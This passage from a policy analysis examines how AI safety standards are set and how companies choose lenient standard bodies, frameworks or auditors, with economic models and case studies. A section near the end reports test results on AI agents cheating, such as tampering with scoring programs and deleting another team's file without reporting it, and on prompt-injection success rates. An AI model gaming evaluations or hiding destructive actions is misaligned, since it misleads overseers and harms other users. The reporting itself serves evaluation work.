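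Article 41 already allows the Commission to step in when standards neglect fundamental rights, but only after the normal process has failed. A second track would put the Commission in charge from the start. For the hiring tool, the Commission could consult the public on how large a difference in selection rates is acceptable, publish its reasons and set the limit. JTC 21 would then write the procedure for measuring the difference.

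Choosing a measure and setting its limit are difficult to separate completely. Choosing to compare selection rates, rather than the number of qualified applicants the tool rejects, is already a choice about fairness. The Commission would therefore have to choose the measure as well as the limit. It would need more staff than the dozen officials who could review the drafts in 2025, because writing drafts takes far longer.

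Consumer groups have long supported a similar division of labour. While legislators were debating the AI Act, BEUC argued that standards should deal with technical matters and not define fundamental rights. Consumer representatives still work in the committees, though. ANEC, already active throughout JTC 21, set up its own task force on AI and consumers in 2025. CEN and CENELEC would probably object to a second track, since they already want common specifications confined to exceptional cases.

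The other academic proposal is for established standards bodies to partner with newer, faster institutions. A government testing institute or an industry forum could develop a test within months and update it as models changed. A standards body could then put the test through wider consultation and a vote. NIST's zero drafts and the Publicly Available Specifications of ISO and IEC already work roughly like this.

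Partnerships would deal better with the shortage of expertise, particularly for the most advanced models, for which no European standards exist. They would do less about capture, because many of the people who know how to test these models work for the companies that build them. The standards body would have to examine the partner's draft properly instead of approving it to save time. A government partner can also lose its independence, as the White House's move to take closer control of the American testing centre shows.

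The proposals could work together if the Commission decided how much harm was acceptable and a partnership developed the test. For human oversight, a testing institute could measure how often recruiters catch planted errors under different working conditions, JTC 21 could turn the best method into a standard procedure, and the Commission could set the pass mark. A company that objected to the pass mark would have to argue with a public institution, whose documents a job applicant could ask to see.

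## Forum shopping among standards bodies

A company that expects to lose an argument in one committee can sometimes take its text to another. In law, forum shopping means picking the court most likely to rule in one's favour. In standard-setting, it means choosing the body or scheme most likely to give the result one wants. A company with a draft can choose which body turns it into a standard, and a company that needs to comply can choose which finished standard to follow. Few companies can do the first, because it takes years of committee work, but even a five-person start-up that has never attended a meeting can do the second.

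### A model of the sponsor's choice

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes how a sponsor that owns a technology chooses a standards body to evaluate it. The sponsor profits if people adopt the technology, and users adopt it only if they expect to benefit. Standards bodies can find out how good the technology is, but they differ in how much they care about the sponsor's profit compared with the users' benefit.

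The users' benefit is *a* + *b* + *c*. Everyone can see *a*, the technology's obvious merits compared with the alternatives. Only the standards body learns *b*, the hidden quality. The last term, *c*, stands for concessions such as a free patent licence, which reduce the sponsor's profit, π. A body endorses the technology if

*a* + *b* + *c* + απ ≥ 0

where α is the weight that it gives to the sponsor's profit. A body with an α of zero cares only about users. Users know how friendly each body is, so they can work out the average quality of what it endorses, and they adopt the technology only if that average is good enough.

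Suppose a company has designed a test for hiring tools and wants employers to adopt it. The test's obvious merits are −4 for employers, because switching to it is a nuisance. Its hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. The company makes no concessions and earns 6 if employers adopt the test.

| | Strict body (α = 0) | Balanced body (α = 1) | Friendly body (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
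| Lowest hidden quality it endorses | 4 | −2 | −5 |
| Chance of endorsement | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| Employers' average benefit if they adopt | 3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Do employers adopt? | Yes | Yes, just | No |
| Company's expected profit | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0 |

A company that wants employers to trust its test does best with a balanced standards body. A friendlier body would endorse the test more often, but employers would ignore the endorsement. A sponsor therefore picks the friendliest body that users still trust.

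The sponsor of a stronger proposal can choose a friendlier body. If the test's obvious merits were −2, employers would trust a body with an α of up to about 1.33, which would endorse the test 80% of the time. Sponsors of stronger proposals also concede less. Suppose a concession worth 1 to employers costs the company 0.75 in profit and lets it use a body that is 10 percentage points more likely to endorse the test. The concession raises the weaker proposal's expected profit from 3.60 to about 3.68 but lowers the stronger proposal's from 4.80 to about 4.73, so it is worth making only for the weaker proposal.

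Forum shopping is not necessarily harmful in this model. The combined expected gain is 3.6 with the balanced body and 2.7 with the strict one, because the strict body rejects many tests whose benefit to the company would outweigh the loss to employers. Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulating the choice of body cannot improve matters for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when a standard is attractive.

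That conclusion is harder to apply to AI safety, because the calculation includes only the sponsor and the users, not the job applicants. An employer may lose nothing if the test misses discrimination, so it has little reason to distrust the body that endorsed the test. The model also depends on users being free to ignore an endorsement. If a law accepted every body's endorsement as proof of compliance, employers might adopt even a poor test, and the company would choose the friendly body for an expected profit of 4.5.

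### The test on real standards bodies

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, checked the model against nearly 60 bodies, almost all of them in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. They gave each body a friendliness score from zero to four, with one point for each of these features:

- It is a special-interest group, typically run by the owners of the technology.
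- All its members are companies.
- It approves standards by simple majority.
- It dates from after 1995.

A second score measured the concessions that a body demands, such as licensing patents free of charge or accepting its ruling in a dispute.

As the model predicts, bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions; the correlation between friendliness and concession scores was −0.53. Bodies that required free licences had an average friendliness score of 0.6, against 1.6 for the rest. The relationship was stronger in fields with many competing bodies, where sponsors have more choice. Friendlier bodies also tended to work in more mature fields, and the economists treated maturity as a rough sign that proposals were more attractive.

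This is decent evidence that standards bodies fit the pattern the model predicts, but weaker evidence about what sponsors do. Chiao and colleagues studied the bodies' written rules, not how individual sponsors chose between bodies. They found the bodies through existing lists and referrals, and could not include any that had already closed. The concessions they studied concerned patents and disputes. In AI safety, the concession that matters might be a tougher test, and nobody seems to have repeated the study for concessions of that kind.

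### Microsoft's document format, 2006 to 2008

The best-known case of a company choosing its standards body concerns the file formats of Microsoft Office. Some governments had begun to ask for documents in open formats, and a rival format, OpenDocument, was heading for ISO approval, which it gained in 2006. Google (2007), which supported OpenDocument, noted that the vote was unanimous. Microsoft wanted ISO approval for its own format, Office Open XML, but announced that it would first take the format to Ecma International, an industry association in Geneva, and seek an ISO standard later.

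Ecma's committee was instructed to write a standard "fully compatible" with Microsoft's formats, according to its own page, Ecma International's *TC45*. Apple, Intel, the British Library and the US Library of Congress all had members on the committee, but none could make improvements that broke compatibility. The standards lawyer Andrew Updegrove called the exercise a rubber stamp in *Terms of Microsoft's Ecma Submission*. He favoured OpenDocument, but the committee's instructions support his description. They also give a respectable reason for the restriction, that people had a huge number of existing Office documents and needed a standard that could represent them without loss.

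Ecma published its standard in December 2006 and submitted it to ISO and IEC the same month. As a liaison organisation, it could use a fast track that skipped the usual drafting stages. National bodies had a month to report contradictions with existing standards and then five months to vote.

The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 29500 failed in the ballot that closed on 2 September 2007. Of the votes from participating members, 53% were in favour, short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were against, above the 25% limit (ISO announcement in Cover Pages, *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard*, 2007).

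By then the contest had reached the national bodies. In Sweden, 23 new members joined the standards institute shortly before its vote, some only the day before, according to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007). A Microsoft employee had emailed two partner companies, asking them to take part and mentioning marketing activities and extra support. In the Microsoft blog post *Open XML*, the company's standards director wrote that the employee had withdrawn the message within hours and that it had not affected the vote. The institute annulled its "yes" vote and abstained. The official reason for the annulment was that one member had voted twice, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid*.

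A failed fast-track ballot leads to a meeting on the comments, which in this case numbered 3,500. ISO (2008) reduced these to just over 1,000 separate issues, which delegates had five days to settle in Geneva in February 2008. They discussed only a small part of these and voted on the rest. Countries then had 30 days to change their original votes, and enough did for the draft to pass. Approval among participating members rose to 75%, and votes against fell to 14% of the total.

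Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces their letters and the response from the heads of ISO and IEC. South Africa complained that the meeting had discussed only 67 of Ecma's 1,027 responses to the comments. It also objected to the growing use of the joint committee to "circumvent the consensus-building process" and to the ability of large multinationals to influence many national bodies at once.

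The heads of ISO and IEC replied that the delegates had agreed to the voting method themselves, by 29 votes to none with two abstentions. They called the complaint that nobody had released a final text "Correct but irrelevant", because the rules required countries to judge only the original draft and the agreed changes. In August 2008 the appeals failed to get the two-thirds support they needed on the two organisations' management boards, according to *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals*.

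The model's sponsor has to compromise between a friendly body and a trusted one, but Microsoft used both in turn. Ecma settled most of the content before ISO lent its reputation to the standard. To get ISO's approval, Microsoft had to accept a version that differed substantially from the one in Office 2007. But the countries had much less influence than if they had written the standard, because they were correcting a finished text of Microsoft's design under a deadline.

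SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, belongs to the same joint committee of ISO and IEC that handled Microsoft's format. NIST's zero drafts would also arrive as ready-made text, but NIST plans to send them through the ordinary stages, which give other countries time to rewrite them.

### Taking international texts into Europe

The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links CEN to ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 links CENELEC to IEC. Under these agreements, the European bodies can adopt an international standard unchanged, or the two sides can develop a single text and vote on it in parallel. This avoids much duplicated work. It also means a company that gets the wording it wants in SC 42 may not have to win the argument again in Europe.

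Large technology companies seem to have hoped for this when they pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission rejected that standard for the AI Act. In the model's terms, the Commission was an unusual user because it could examine the standard's hidden quality itself and did not have to rely on ISO's reputation.

The companies' preference for SC 42 is poor evidence that they wanted a lenient text. A company that sells in 40 countries saves money if one standard covers them all, so it would prefer the international text even if that text were stricter. Stronger evidence would be the same company asking for a separate European standard on a different subject, where SC 42's text was tougher. The committees' papers might show whether this happened, but they are confidential.

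Critics of the companies who wanted strict rules also had good reason to prefer JTC 21 to SC 42. The American and Chinese standards bodies have no vote in JTC 21, Commission officials attend its meetings, and its text has to fit a law that protects fundamental rights. JTC 21 itself also chose between forums when it declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

Europe has a much stronger claim to write the standards for its own law than a company has to pick its examiner. But both sides knew that the choice of committee would largely determine which countries and officials had a say.

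### Facial recognition at the ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Governments are its members, but companies can pay to join its standards work and submit proposals directly. At ISO, a company has to go through a national standards body.

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, citing leaked documents, that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other kinds of surveillance. ISO and IEC already had a joint subcommittee on biometrics, so the companies could have taken their facial recognition proposals there instead.

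The ITU offered them two advantages. First, governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt its standards as policy, according to the newspaper, so an approved standard could help a Chinese camera maker sell there. Second, according to human rights campaigners, hardly any experts on rights, consumer protection or data protection attended the ITU's meetings. A proposal on how a city should store and search images of its residents' faces would therefore be reviewed by engineers and officials, most of whom had no particular reason to object.

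The companies also had innocent reasons to work through the ITU, although their choice looks like forum shopping. ZTE makes telecommunications equipment and China Telecom runs networks, so the ITU is their natural forum. Dahua, which makes surveillance cameras, is a less obvious member. Chinese companies have not avoided the other bodies either, since a Huawei vice-president chaired SC 42 for years. The press reports do not show that the companies chose the ITU for its leniency. That would take either a requirement that the biometrics subcommittee insisted on and the ITU's text left out, or a proposal that failed in one body and reappeared in the other, and the reports contain neither.

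The case shows how badly the model's safeguard can work for surveillance standards. The government that buys the cameras is the user and may be satisfied with them, but the people whose faces the cameras record have no way to refuse the standard.

### American laws that let companies choose a framework

The second kind of forum shopping needs no committee work, because a law accepts more than one existing standard. Legislators in three American states have written such choices into AI laws, with rather different wording.

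| Law | Key words | What following a framework does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or another that is "substantially equivalent to or more stringent" | Forms part of a defence | Legislators replaced it before it took effect |
| Texas, 2025 | A NIST profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" | Forms part of a defence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
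| California, 2025 | "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | Gives no defence; developers must describe their approach | In force since 1 January 2026 |

Colorado's 2024 act was the most careful of the three. A company that had broken it could defend itself if it had discovered the problem, for example through testing or an internal review, had fixed it, and was otherwise following a suitable framework. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, a company could follow NIST's framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, which read literally meant both, or another recognised framework at least roughly as strict as the act. The attorney general could also designate others. A company could therefore choose among frameworks, but could not choose one that was weaker than the act.

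No company got to use this defence. A federal court blocked enforcement of the act on 27 April 2026 after a challenge by the AI company xAI (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May. As of 20 November, the new law was still due to start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

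The replacement puts its main duties in the law itself. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an employer that rejects an applicant with the help of a hiring tool has 30 days to explain the tool's part in the decision. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer must provide one where commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training and the authority to change the decision, and must not "default to the system output". These duties do not refer to NIST or ISO, so an employer cannot meet them by picking a convenient framework. The attorney general, not a standards committee, writes the detailed rules.

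Texas gives companies more choice than Colorado does. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided the company "substantially complies" with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The law does not specify who must recognise the framework, and it lacks Colorado's condition that an alternative be as strict as the act. A toolmaker could choose a framework that requires only a written policy over one that requires testing for differences in selection rates, and argue that both are internationally recognised.

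Forum shopping can do only limited damage in Texas, because the state's AI act requires little of most companies. Its main prohibitions cover deliberate conduct, such as building an AI system in order to discriminate unlawfully, and following a framework excuses a company only if it has also found the violation. A less obvious problem is that the law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile. The White House has already told NIST to revise its main AI framework, and if the profile changes too, the conditions for the Texas defence will change without a vote in the state.

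California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. These must describe, among other things, how the developers approach incorporating the standards and best practices listed in the table. The act does not name specific documents, so a developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework or guidance from the Frontier Model Forum. If the Forum's papers count as industry consensus, its members can both write the best practice and choose it, which combines the two kinds of forum shopping.

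Still, California's approach has an advantage over a defence because the developer's choice of standards is public and the act requires the developer to comply with its published framework. Critics can read the framework and ask why a stricter standard is missing.

California may also give developers a choice of examiner. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that another law signed in 2026, SB 813, made California the first state to certify independent organisations that verify AI companies' safety claims. If several organisations are certified and developers can choose among them, developers will be in much the same position as the sponsor in the model, and the state's conditions for certification will limit how far any of the organisations can favour them.

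### Choosing for fit and choosing for leniency

A choice of standards is harmless if it changes a company's paperwork but not how well people are protected. A company that already runs its information security under ISO/IEC 27001 will find ISO/IEC 42001 convenient because the two share a structure. An American start-up with no certificates may prefer NIST's framework because it is free. If the law separately requires both companies to keep their hiring tools' errors below the same limit, and someone checks that they comply, the choice of standard makes no difference to a job applicant.

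Buyers can also discourage vendors from choosing a lenient standard when the buyers themselves would bear the harm. A bank that loses money whenever an AI agent makes an unauthorised payment will want to know what the agent's certificate covers. It has much less reason to question the certificate for a lending tool that wrongly refuses applicants, because it would never hear from those people again.

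A company's choice of the more lenient standard does not show that leniency was the reason, since the lenient one is often cheaper, better known or older. The order of events would be better evidence. For example, a company might commission a trial audit against a strict standard, fail on bias testing, and three months later announce its commitment to a standard that doesn't require bias testing. It might also submit the same draft to a second committee after the first demanded changes. Internal emails would help too, but outsiders usually see them only after a lawsuit.

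Researchers could look for signs of forum shopping by comparing many companies. Suppose they tested 100 hiring tools for bias before the makers chose a standard, and 30 failed. Half the makers then chose a strict standard and half a lenient one. If they chose the standard that best fit their tools, and fit was unrelated to bias, about 15 of the failing tools should end up in each group. If 25 were in the lenient group and only five in the strict one, the most likely explanation would be that makers of failing tools chose the lenient standard because it was lenient.

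If the researchers tested the tools only after firms had adopted a standard, the strict group might look better because its members had to fix their products to meet the standard. That result would show the standard's benefits but would not be evidence of forum shopping.

Nobody appears to have collected such data for AI. California's law will produce some of the evidence needed, because a large developer that makes a material change to its published framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that drops a demanding standard after a bad test result would have to explain the decision publicly, though it would choose which reasons to give.

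## Whether more standards raise or lower safety requirements

A developer that switches from a demanding standard to an easier one lowers its own safeguards. If enough developers do the same, the owner of the demanding standard may relax it to win them back. The result is dilution, in which weaker standards replace stronger ones and companies have to do less in practice.

### The dilution argument

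The argument that competing standards lead to dilution has four premises:

1. Companies may choose which standard to follow.
2. A stricter standard costs more to meet.
3. Buyers and regulators cannot tell a strict standard from a lax one.
4. The organisations behind the standards earn money from the companies they certify.

If the first three are true, a company gets the same reward for the cheaper certificate and will choose it. The fourth gives the owner of the strict standard a reason to lower its requirements when customers leave. All four are plausible for at least part of the AI market, but some matter much more than others.

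Suppose 100 companies sell hiring tools, and each tool wrongly rejects several hundred qualified applicants a year. A strict standard requires companies to test their tools for bias and fix it, which prevents 100 of those rejections per tool. Meeting the standard costs the best-prepared company €1,000 a year, the next €2,000, and so on up to €100,000. Employers prefer certified tools, so certification earns a company an extra €50,000 a year before compliance costs. Fifty companies get certified, including one that just breaks even, and together they prevent 5,000 wrongful rejections a year.

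A second organisation then offers a lax standard, which prevents only 20 wrongful rejections per tool and costs each company a fifth as much. Employers can't see the difference, so either certificate earns a company €50,000, and all 100 companies choose the lax one. Twice as many tools are now certified, but the number of wrongful rejections prevented has fallen to 2,000. If employers later realise how little the certificates mean and cut what they pay for them to €18,000, ten companies drop out and the number of rejections prevented falls to 1,800.

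The table shows what happens when one premise at a time is false.

| Situation | Strict certificates | Lax certificates | Wrongful rejections prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strict standard exists | 50 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Both exist and all four premises are true | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| A law requires the strict standard (premise 1 false) | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 30 companies must run the strict tests anyway (premise 2 partly false) | Up to 30 | At least 70 | 4,400 |
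| Employers can tell the standards apart (premise 3 false) | 40 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Grants pay for the strict standard (premise 4 false) | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |

Taking away the companies' choice has the largest effect, although some of them might stop selling hiring tools rather than pay up to €100,000.

The second premise is false for companies that already have another reason to meet the strict requirements. In the example, a foreign regulator requires the 30 best-prepared companies to run the strict tests. Their tools prevent 3,000 wrongful rejections whichever certificate the companies hold, and the other 70 companies' tools prevent 1,400 under the lax standard. Companies that sell in Europe may be in this position once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply.

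If employers can tell the standards apart, they might pay €50,000 more for a tool with the strict certificate and €18,000 more for one with the lax certificate. They value the lax certificate at more than a fifth of the strict one because the first improvements are the most valuable to them. The 40 companies with the lowest costs then do better with the strict standard, and the next 50 do better with the lax one. The total is again 5,000.

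The fourth premise matters least to applicants. If grants paid for the strict standard, its owner could keep it strict indefinitely, but companies would still buy the cheaper certificate and nobody would use the strict standard.

### When buyers understand the labels

*Competing Environmental Labels*, by Fischer and Lyon, models two labels whose organisations each choose how strict to be, whereas Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping treats each body's attitude as fixed. One organisation is a non-profit that wants to maximise environmental improvement, and the other is an industry association that wants to maximise the industry's profit. Grants, donations or membership dues fund the labels, and consumers know exactly what each label means. This drops the third and fourth premises of the dilution argument, but a second label can still do harm in the model.

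In the model, a company that makes an improvement of size *s* pays θ*s*, where θ is its cost per unit of improvement and differs between companies. Consumers pay a price *p*(*s*) that rises with the improvement, but more and more slowly. A company adopts a label with standard *s* if

*p*(*s*) − θ*s* > *p*(0)

which means that it earns more with the label than by doing nothing. A stricter label attracts fewer companies. The non-profit therefore raises its standard until the extra improvement from the companies that stay only just makes up for the loss of those that leave. The industry association usually stops much earlier, because it cares about profits.

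In Fischer and Lyon's example, companies' costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 and the price is ln(1 + *s*). Multiplying each standard by the share of companies that adopt it gives the total improvement.

| Labels available | Standard | Share of companies | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit only | 9.00 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Industry only | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both | 9.00 (non-profit) and 1.53 (industry) | 8.4% and 42.3% | 1.40 |

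Competition makes the industry association relax its standard from 2.16 to 1.53, and the non-profit label loses nearly half its companies. The total improvement is still the same as with the non-profit label alone, because many companies that would have done nothing now make small improvements.

The exact tie arises because costs are spread evenly, as they are in the hiring example. When employers can tell the standards apart, the introduction of the lax standard leads ten companies to switch from the strict one, and each then prevents 80 fewer wrongful rejections. Another 40 companies that had no certificate adopt the lax standard and prevent 20 each, so the loss and the gain are both 800. If 20 companies had switched and only 30 uncertified companies had adopted the lax standard, the loss would have been 1,600 and the gain 600.

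With less even costs, Fischer and Lyon found that two labels can produce less improvement than the non-profit label alone. In one simulation, the non-profit relaxed its standard as its share of companies fell from 80% to 20%. In another, it made its standard stricter as its share fell from 16% to 5%. Competition therefore doesn't always weaken the strict standard, but a stricter standard may achieve little if few companies follow it. Trellis' *How to Maximize the Performance of Ecolabels*, a reply to an article by Lyon, similarly argues that the stricter labels from non-profits don't always have the greatest impact.

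Applying the model to AI suggests that the effect of an easier standard depends on which companies would use it. It probably adds protection if most are start-ups that could never afford to meet the demanding standard, but it reduces protection if most are large developers that would otherwise have met it.

Adding up improvements across developers makes sense for hiring tools, where preventing one wrongful rejection is worth about as much as preventing another. It makes less sense for the most severe dangers, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Small improvements at 40 developers therefore do not make up for a serious lapse at one.

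### Competition between auditors

A standard can also become weaker in practice without any change to its text. If companies can choose among auditors who apply the same standard, an auditor can attract customers by being lenient. Some of the best evidence for this comes from car inspections.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests carried out by 11,423 garages and other facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state set both the emissions rules and the price of a test, so garages could not attract customers by charging less, but they could by passing cars that should have failed. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs could be worth thousands of dollars a year.

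The researchers counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. For each additional rival, the pass rate was about 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after controlling for mileage, age, model, year and neighbourhood. Because 93% of cars passed, the increase is better judged against the other 7%, where one more rival meant that about one car in 100 passed when it should have failed.

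Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the New York City police, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. They had no customers to lose but could still have learned tricks from nearby garages, which suggests that competition, rather than learning, made other garages lenient. The effect of competition was also stronger for cars from model year 2000 or earlier, whose results were easier to manipulate. New garages, which had few regular customers, were more likely than established ones to respond to competition with leniency.

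But competition from nearby garages explains only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. The average garage had 1.6 rivals within two blocks, which would account for only about two such cars in every 100. Drivers can go further than two blocks, so the full effect of letting them choose a garage is probably larger.

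If inspectors are lenient, stricter rules may not help much. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied a state that tightened its emissions limits and found that more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change. Owners probably could not have repaired so many cars that quickly, so manipulation is the more likely explanation. Similarly, a committee could add a demanding bias test to an AI standard and see little improvement if certifiers were lenient to keep their clients.

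In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figure was typically higher. The researchers tested a remedy for two years on a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully and falsely declared far fewer factories compliant. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

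This is stronger evidence than the emissions study because the researchers randomly assigned factories to the new system. Both groups faced the same legal limit, so the improvement came from changing how auditors worked, not from a stricter standard. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is harder to know which mattered most.

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 resembles the old system in Gujarat because companies choose their own certifiers, and even an accredited certifier wants to keep its clients. A single worldwide AI standard would end competition between standards, but companies could still look for the most lenient auditor.

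### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit-rating agencies compete in both ways, because each one writes its own criteria and also applies them. Moody's and S&P dominated the industry until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used Fitch's growth to examine what competition did to the two older agencies' ratings. They found three changes:

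- Ratings went up.
- Ratings became less closely related to the yields that investors demanded on bonds.
- Ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

The three results together suggest that the quality of ratings fell. Safer borrowers could explain the higher ratings, but would not obviously explain why ratings became worse at predicting default. Borrowers pay the agencies, so an agency with a new rival has a reason to please them. Still, the study shows that the decline coincided with Fitch's growth, and Becker and Milbourn offer several possible explanations.

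The second result fits poorly with the dilution argument, which assumes that buyers are fooled. Bond yields followed the ratings less closely than before, so investors seem to have relied partly on their own judgement. The ratings may have kept their value because financial rules often refer to them. If a pension fund can hold only bonds above a certain rating, a high rating is useful to the borrower even when the fund's managers doubt it.

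The same could happen with AI standards that have legal force. An AI toolmaker in Texas may want to follow a framework that counts towards a legal defence even if none of its customers think highly of it. Better-informed buyers would not solve this, so the people who decide which frameworks count would have to check how strict each one is.

### Rival forest labels

In forestry, the standards themselves competed. Environmental groups including Greenpeace and WWF started the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a global forest convention. A year later, the American Forest and Paper Association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave companies more flexibility. According to Fischer and Lyon, by about 2012 FSC had certified 143 million hectares of forest, while SFI and the other labels in its international alliance had certified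 232 million.

The more flexible labels won more area, as the dilution argument predicts. But SFI became stronger over time. Companies originally reported on their own compliance, but SFI later introduced outside audits and became independent of the trade association that founded it. Meanwhile, supporters of FSC kept attacking SFI in public. In 2005, a group of them bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that compared SFI to a fox guarding a henhouse.

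Competition probably helped here, because FSC showed that a stricter label was feasible and gave critics something to compare SFI with. Companies that sold paper to well-known brands also had reason to worry about such advertisements. It is hard to be sure, because the industry might have made some of the same changes without a rival. Outside audits also don't by themselves make logging rules stricter.

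Public criticism hasn't generally made industry labels as strict as others. *Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods* compared 51 agricultural labels by the number and importance of their requirements. Labels with industry sponsors were less strict and provided fewer public benefits than the others. Judging the effect of competition would require knowing whether this gap was narrowing or widening, which the comparison doesn't show.

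Garages and forest companies had different audiences. Drivers were happy to get lenient inspections, and nobody else saw how the inspectors reached their results. SFI's rules were public, and its critics had the time and expertise to read them. AI management certificates are in some ways closer to car inspections, because the audit report usually stays with the company. But outsiders can test many AI models themselves, which is a considerable advantage.

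### Certificates and cheating AI agents

On 1 December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

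| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but a buyer could not have used the certificates to predict these results. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which is most of the table's range. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its Claude Fable 5.2.

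The certificates may not even cover the work that produced these models. According to CEPA, Google has certified only parts of its AI operations. Google DeepMind, another part of the company, develops the models that Google Cloud sells access to, so the auditors may have looked only at how the cloud business provides the models, not at how Google trains them.

The results show that a buyer who wants to know how an agent behaves needs a test of that particular model. Even a certificate that covered everything would not guarantee a low rate of cheating, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how often a system may fail. For the same reason, the results don't show that any company broke the standard or that an auditor was too lenient. They also don't show that competition between standards diluted the requirements, since competition may have had nothing to do with the results.

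Gray Swan's test repeats each version of a scenario only five times, so its results are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, although chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Gray Swan also has commercial interests. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for its public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models did best. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, though it is not evidence of bias. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does not sell evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. That supports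 Gray Swan's finding that cheating is common, but not its ranking of the models.

A buyer can't rely on the cheating score alone, either. The newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, or hidden instructions from an attacker. When models faced series of 15 attacks, at least one attack succeeded in 2.3% of the series against Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company that wants an agent to read emails from strangers might care more about this result than about cheating.

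Public tests of this kind weaken the third premise of the dilution argument because they help buyers tell products apart. Kolter hopes they will lead AI companies to compete on safety as well as capability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The tracker is too new to show whether that will happen. Developers might also improve their scores by training models on the test, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private.

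### Looking for dilution in AI standards

To show that competition has weakened an AI standard, a researcher would need to find a requirement that became less strict after a rival standard appeared, and evidence that the rival was the reason. It is hard to find a case where anyone has shown this, or shown that competition strengthened a standard. The standards are young, and SC 42 does not have to review ISO/IEC 42001 until 2028.

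AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, would be better to study because it changes every quarter. A researcher could list the tests each version requires and check whether the list got shorter after a competing certificate came out. The share of applicants that fail would be just as important. If it fell from 30% to 5% while the standard's text stayed the same, either the agents had improved or the testers had become more lenient. Running the same independent test on newly certified agents each quarter would help show which had happened.

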